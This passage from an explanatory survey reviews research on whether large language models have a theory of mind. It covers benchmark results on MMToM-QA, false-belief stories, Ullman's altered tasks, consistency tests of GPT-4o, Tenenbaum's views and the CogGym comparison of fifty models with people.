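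Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) describe a similar method, LAIP, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. An LLM proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and estimates how likely each possible action is under each hypothesis. LAIP then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is, given the person's actions. They tested it only on the 300 goal questions, where it scored 67.5% with GPT-4. People score 74.0% on these questions from text alone, and GPT-4 by itself scores 34.0%.

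On updated beliefs, LAIP raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 80.4%, well above people's 65.0% from the text. It scored only 46.6% when the question states that the person has a false belief, compared with 76.7% for people. LAIP's average is therefore fairly close to the human one, but its low scores come on different questions, so by the definitions used earlier it is approaching human-level on goals without being human-like.

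### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Sclar and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, tested several of these models on 200 of the text-only questions. Some objects in the simulator appear in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge, so the researchers replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters. The human scores in the table are for the original wording, so the comparison with the models' scores is approximate.

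| Text only | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| o1, low effort | 96.1 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1 | 44.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 39.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5 | 24.5 | 49.0 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini answered nearly all the belief questions correctly, including the kind that GPT-4 had almost always got wrong. A model could get these scores by using the simple rule about where people look, so they don't prove that the models follow a person's beliefs over time. On goals, o1 scored only a little above chance, and the Chinese model R1 scored so far below chance that it must have been making a systematic error. More reasoning helped o3-mini but not o1, which scored about 76% at every effort setting.

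Kim and colleagues also developed a method called thought-tracing, in which an LLM writes down four guesses about what the person is thinking, revises them after each action and gives more weight to those that explain the action best. Together with step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-4o's overall score to 69.0%, but its score on goals only to 42.9%. The researchers reviewed the method's mistakes and found that when a person kept coming across an object and leaving it alone, the LLMs often guessed that the person wanted it. This is much like the error Jin and colleagues suspected in GPT-4V. Kim and colleagues note that their method may have contributed to it, because it makes the LLM spell out everything the person sees.

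The version of *AutoToM* published at the NeurIPS conference also compares the method with reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms them across five benchmarks, including MMToM-QA. *AutoToM* averaged 82.4% over the five, and o3-mini averaged 73.9%.

### Results from 2026

PDDL-Mind, a method described in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), has the highest score so far. An LLM translates the story into a formal planning language, and an ordinary program works out where everything is after each action. The LLM then answers the question from that verified record. Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MMToM-QA* (2026), an online leaderboard, lists PDDL-Mind at 88.3% with GPT-4o, above the 82.5% that people score from the text. If that score is right, much of GPT-4o's trouble with the benchmark came from errors in tracking where things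 were in the apartment rather than in inferring the person's beliefs and goals. However, the leaderboard's entries may not all come from the same test, because it also lists thought-tracing at 69%, the score that Kim and colleagues obtained on their 200 renamed questions.

*Video-Only ToM* (2026) describes a way to adjust a multimodal model's internal activity using the benchmark's training data. It raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 38.2% to 66.3% on video alone, close to the human score of 68.9%. Researchers have also tested other new methods on MMToM-QA. *MindZero* (2026) trains models without labelled mental states, and *UserHarness* (2026) has an LLM agent track what a user sees, believes and wants.

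No one appears to have published MMToM-QA scores for the leading models of late 2026. The newest reasoning models with published scores are o1, o3-mini and others from late 2024 and early 2025, and their low scores on goals may well be out of date. These models also worked from text, or from video that other software had turned into text. No one has yet tested whether a current model can watch Emily walk past the wine glass, read that the cupcake is in the microwave, and combine the two.

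## Whether language models have a theory of mind

The best-known evidence that LLMs have a theory of mind comes from short false-belief stories in plain text, which demand less of a model than MMToM-QA does. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, tested 11 models on 40 such tasks. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam thinks is in it. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch so that the models could not rely on memory.

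Each task has eight versions: the false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed copy of all four. A model had to solve all eight to get credit for the task. There are 640 prompts in total, or 16 per task, according to the preprint of the same paper (Kosinski, 2023). A model that guessed at random between two answers, such as popcorn and chocolate, on every prompt would solve about one task in 65,000. A model that always repeated the container's label would also fail, because of the true-belief versions.

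GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20%, and older models solved none. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score to that of six-year-olds, but the children's score comes from earlier studies that did not use the same tasks.

By 2026, stories like these were no longer hard for the leading models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several Sally-Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini. Some of the stories required working out what one character thinks another believes, and Grok-3-mini made the only error, on one of those.

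A more sensitive test uses probabilities. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot ran one for a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a volume of workshop proceedings. In the test, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers. The model estimates the chance that Alice will look first in each one. In an earlier experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults who knew where the violin was gave that container a probability 11 percentage points higher than adults who didn't know. Psychologists call this effect of one's own knowledge the curse of knowledge.

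GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% whether or not the story revealed where the violin was. GPT-4o gave blue only 43% when the story did not reveal the location and about 77% when it did. People gave blue between 59% and 71%. GPT-5 therefore did better than people at tracking what Alice believes, though it isn't obvious that total certainty is right when Alice will come back to find the containers in a new order. It did not match how people answer, since its probabilities were roughly 30 to 40 points higher than theirs. When asked to predict people's answers, it also overestimated how strongly they would favor blue, putting it at 80–85%.

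### Small changes to the stories

The main objection to the early results came from Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist who also worked on AGENT. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed the stories so that the character would no longer be fooled. In one version the popcorn bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't matter, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman argues that researchers should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score. GPT-4's low scores on false beliefs in MMToM-QA a year later lend support to that advice.

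But a model could answer wrongly about the transparent bag for a reason other than lacking a theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. It is debatable whether this kind of common sense about seeing is part of theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, although still much better than the LLMs.

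The 2026 results answer a good part of Ullman's objection. De Haan and his coauthors wrote new stories based on his alterations, in case the originals were in the models' training data. In one, Jake finds a see-through box that is labelled "nike shoes" but contains children's toys. GPT-5, Claude and R1 all correctly answered that he believes it contains toys. Claude, whose reasoning can be switched off, scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it, excluding two stories that every model failed.

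In one of the two exceptions, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The intended answer to where Adu will look when he comes back is the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and in its written reasoning it called the story "a classic false belief task". In the other exception, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium.

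Claude's error looks like the kind Ullman described, in which a familiar pattern overrides a detail that changes the answer. But the items are open to dispute. Both stories end with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that he is mistaken. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people and used only one story per alteration. They suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice the difference. They also attribute the reasoning models' gains to finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

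### Two versions of the same problem

A different approach is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a theory of mind has to be a theory, meaning one set of principles that both predicts and explains behaviour. They test whether a model's principles combine beliefs, desires and costs sensibly, apply to different situations, and stay the same whether the model is predicting behaviour or explaining it. A model could meet all three criteria without reasoning as people do. The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

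In the first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Muchovej and colleagues did not recruit human participants. They compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based program that represents human judgement, and with simpler programs that ignore beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

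GPT-4o agreed most closely with the full program. The task is easy, since Jason should open the nearby box in 85% of cases and cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. But GPT-4o was also right in some of the cases where he should cross the room, and it matched the full program better than it matched one that always picks the box.

The second task has an exact counterpart to every fruit problem, with films in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. Someone at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. The films are action, romance or both, and the person has beliefs about which is which. The paper's abstract describes GPT-4o as failing this task, which slightly overstates the result, since its answers still matched the full program best, though less closely than before. The clearer problem is that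 GPT-4o's answers to one task poorly predicted its answers to the other. The correlation was 0.48 for predicted actions and 0.78 for inferred beliefs, but only 0.18 for inferred desires.

The third study tested whether GPT-4o's predictions were consistent with its explanations. GPT-4o had already predicted actions from mental states, so Muchovej and colleagues could apply Bayes' rule to those predictions, as in inverse planning, to calculate which mental states it should infer from an action. They then asked it to infer the mental states directly and compared its answers with the calculated ones.

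Suppose a model predicts that Jason, who dislikes apples, will walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains just apples. If the model is then told that he walked to the basket, it should infer that he thinks this. If it infers instead that he expected oranges in the box, it contradicts itself, because it predicted that he would open the box if he expected oranges. A second, more lenient check accepted any inferred mental state that would lead the model to predict the observed action. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both tasks.

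The lenient check gives the study's strongest evidence, because a model could pass it with a theory of mind quite unlike a human one. The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence, because a sensible person might mind waiting an extra 85 minutes more than walking 50 steps, and without human participants nobody knows how well people's answers to the two tasks would correlate. GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning at length first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other LLMs to do no better, but GPT-5 was almost perfect with Alice's violin, where GPT-4o did poorly, so that may not hold.

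### Matching answers or matching computations

Some of the disagreement is about what would count as having a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish two standards. The first requires a model to attribute the same mental states as people do when given the same behaviour. The second also requires the model to use the same kind of computation as people do. A stricter version of the second requires this computation to use a theory of how minds cause actions, working backwards from actions to mental states.

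Hu and colleagues use multiplication as an analogy. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, until someone asks for a product that is not in the table. If its developers add each missed product afterward, its score keeps rising, but it still cannot multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that companies do something similar when they update their models on published test items, a practice the researchers call "training away". New stories such as the one about the shoe box guard against memorized items, but not against training on many stories of the same type.

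Most of the evidence that LLMs have a theory of mind uses the first standard, and most of the evidence against it concerns the second. De Haan and his coauthors explicitly treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard. Muchovej and colleagues fall in between, since they require a theory but accept one that differs from people's.

In practice, both sides have to rely on behaviour, because a model's answers don't directly show the computation that produced them. But the second standard changes the choice of test. Hu and colleagues recommend generalization tests such as those in AGENT, which can reveal failures like ToMnet-G's, which did much worse on unfamiliar trials. These tests are harder to apply to a commercial LLM, because outsiders can't inspect or control its training data.

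They also warn against making tests trickier and trickier. A harder story usually has more characters, unusual objects or more physics, and a model may fail because of those. They advise researchers to add control questions for these extra demands and to measure how well people do instead of assuming they would be perfect.

### Tenenbaum's view

Tenenbaum (2026) set out his position on LLMs in *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. He thinks that LLMs are good models of how people use language but fall far short on thinking that combines language with other abilities, including causal reasoning, models of the world and social cognition. This claim is broader than theory of mind, and he does not say outright that LLMs lack one.

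Tenenbaum bases his view of language models on how intelligence develops. In his account, brains are built from the start to model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose well. Infants and animals do this without language, and children can learn language quickly because they already think. AI companies instead begin with a simple mechanism for learning patterns in data and hope that everything else, including social cognition and morality, will emerge as they add data and computing power. He doubts that this is the best route to human-like intelligence, although he calls it "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

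His main evidence is that LLMs' abilities are uneven. He reports that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard national mathematics contest for high school students in December 2025, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He also cites a 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which multimodal models struggled to match people's judgements about physics, causes and other people's minds. These examples show that the models of 2025 were unlike people. They are weaker evidence that scaling can't eliminate the differences, because models have changed a lot since then.

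Tenenbaum proposes instead using the LLM only to turn a description into a short probabilistic program, which is code that specifies what might be true and how likely it is. Ordinary Bayesian inference then works out the answer. In one prototype, people and machines read the results of several canoe races and judge how strong each athlete is and how hard each one tried. The LLM suggests which factors matter, such as strength and effort, and writes a small model that contains only those.

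Participants then made up extra facts, such as one athlete having caught a stomach virus between rounds. The prototype added these to its model, and its judgements were much closer to people's than those of an LLM reasoning in words alone. Judging how hard someone tried is a simple use of theory of mind, so the result is relevant here. But Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary, and it covers a narrow set of problems that his field has studied for years.

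### Fifty models compared with people

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison by a large group of cognitive scientists, with Tenenbaum and Kevin Smith as senior authors. It converts 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format, so that models get the same instructions, materials and response options as the original participants. The experiments cover theory of mind, causal reasoning, moral judgement, language and physics. The researchers ran 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on every question.

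Wu and colleagues scored each model by R², the square of the correlation between its average answers and people's average answers. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers across questions that the model's answers account for. An R² of 0.59 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77, the measure used for the maze and food-truck models. For the human figures, they randomly split an experiment's participants into two halves, compared the halves, and adjusted the result to the full number of participants.

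| R² | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 | – |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in every column. Its gap with humans on video is probably larger than the table shows, because the human figures come only from experiments with enough individual answers. On those experiments, Gemini's R² was 0.59 for text, 0.53 for images and 0.23 for video.

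On text, GPT-5.2 was no closer to people than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI's models got much better at false-belief problems over roughly the same period, so gains in accuracy need not make a model more human-like. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones matched people better. Newer models of the same size were a better match only on video.

CogGym measures how closely a model's answers match people's, not how accurate they are, so a low score doesn't mean that the answers are wrong. Most of the experiments have no right answer, such as those about how much blame someone deserves. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that models scored low because they were more accurate than people. In the 11 experiments with accuracy figures, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73. The difference is not statistically significant, though with so few experiments only a large one would be.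 Gemini's answers were also more like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs.

Models' answers also vary less than people's. When Wu and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as those of different people, Gemini's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. The models did better when asked to predict how a group of people would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best models scored 0.10 on text, compared with 0.05 for people and 0.28 for random answers. The models evidently have some information about human disagreement that their own answers don't reflect.

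Low scores could also result from unreliable human data or mistakes in converting the experiments. To check, the researchers reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with new participants, with 521 participations in total. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini on the same experiments. In three of the 15, Gemini matched the original averages more closely than the new participants did.

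Scores could be too high if models had memorized the published studies. Wu and colleagues showed models the materials from 175 experiments, with identifying details removed, and asked them to name the paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models that came closer to the right title on an experiment did not match people significantly better on it. Models could still have learned a study's findings without its title, but this would have raised their scores, which are still far below the human figures.

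Wu and colleagues plot Gemini's theory of mind results separately but don't give the figures. They report that Gemini's average was lowest for physical reasoning on both images and video, so theory of mind was not its weakest topic in either format. Within a single topic, the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

One of the study's worst mismatches between people and models was on a theory-of-mind item about pirates. The pirates land on an island and walk straight to the spot where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated this at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. Gemini answered 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others.

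GPT-5.2's explanation was that the pirates had made a detour to get the map. A low rating would have been sensible if they had, so the model's mistake came at least partly from misreading the picture. Wu and colleagues picked the item because the models did so badly on it, and it isn't typical even of the paper it came from. When they reran an experiment from the same paper with new participants, Gemini's R² on those participants' answers was 0.84.
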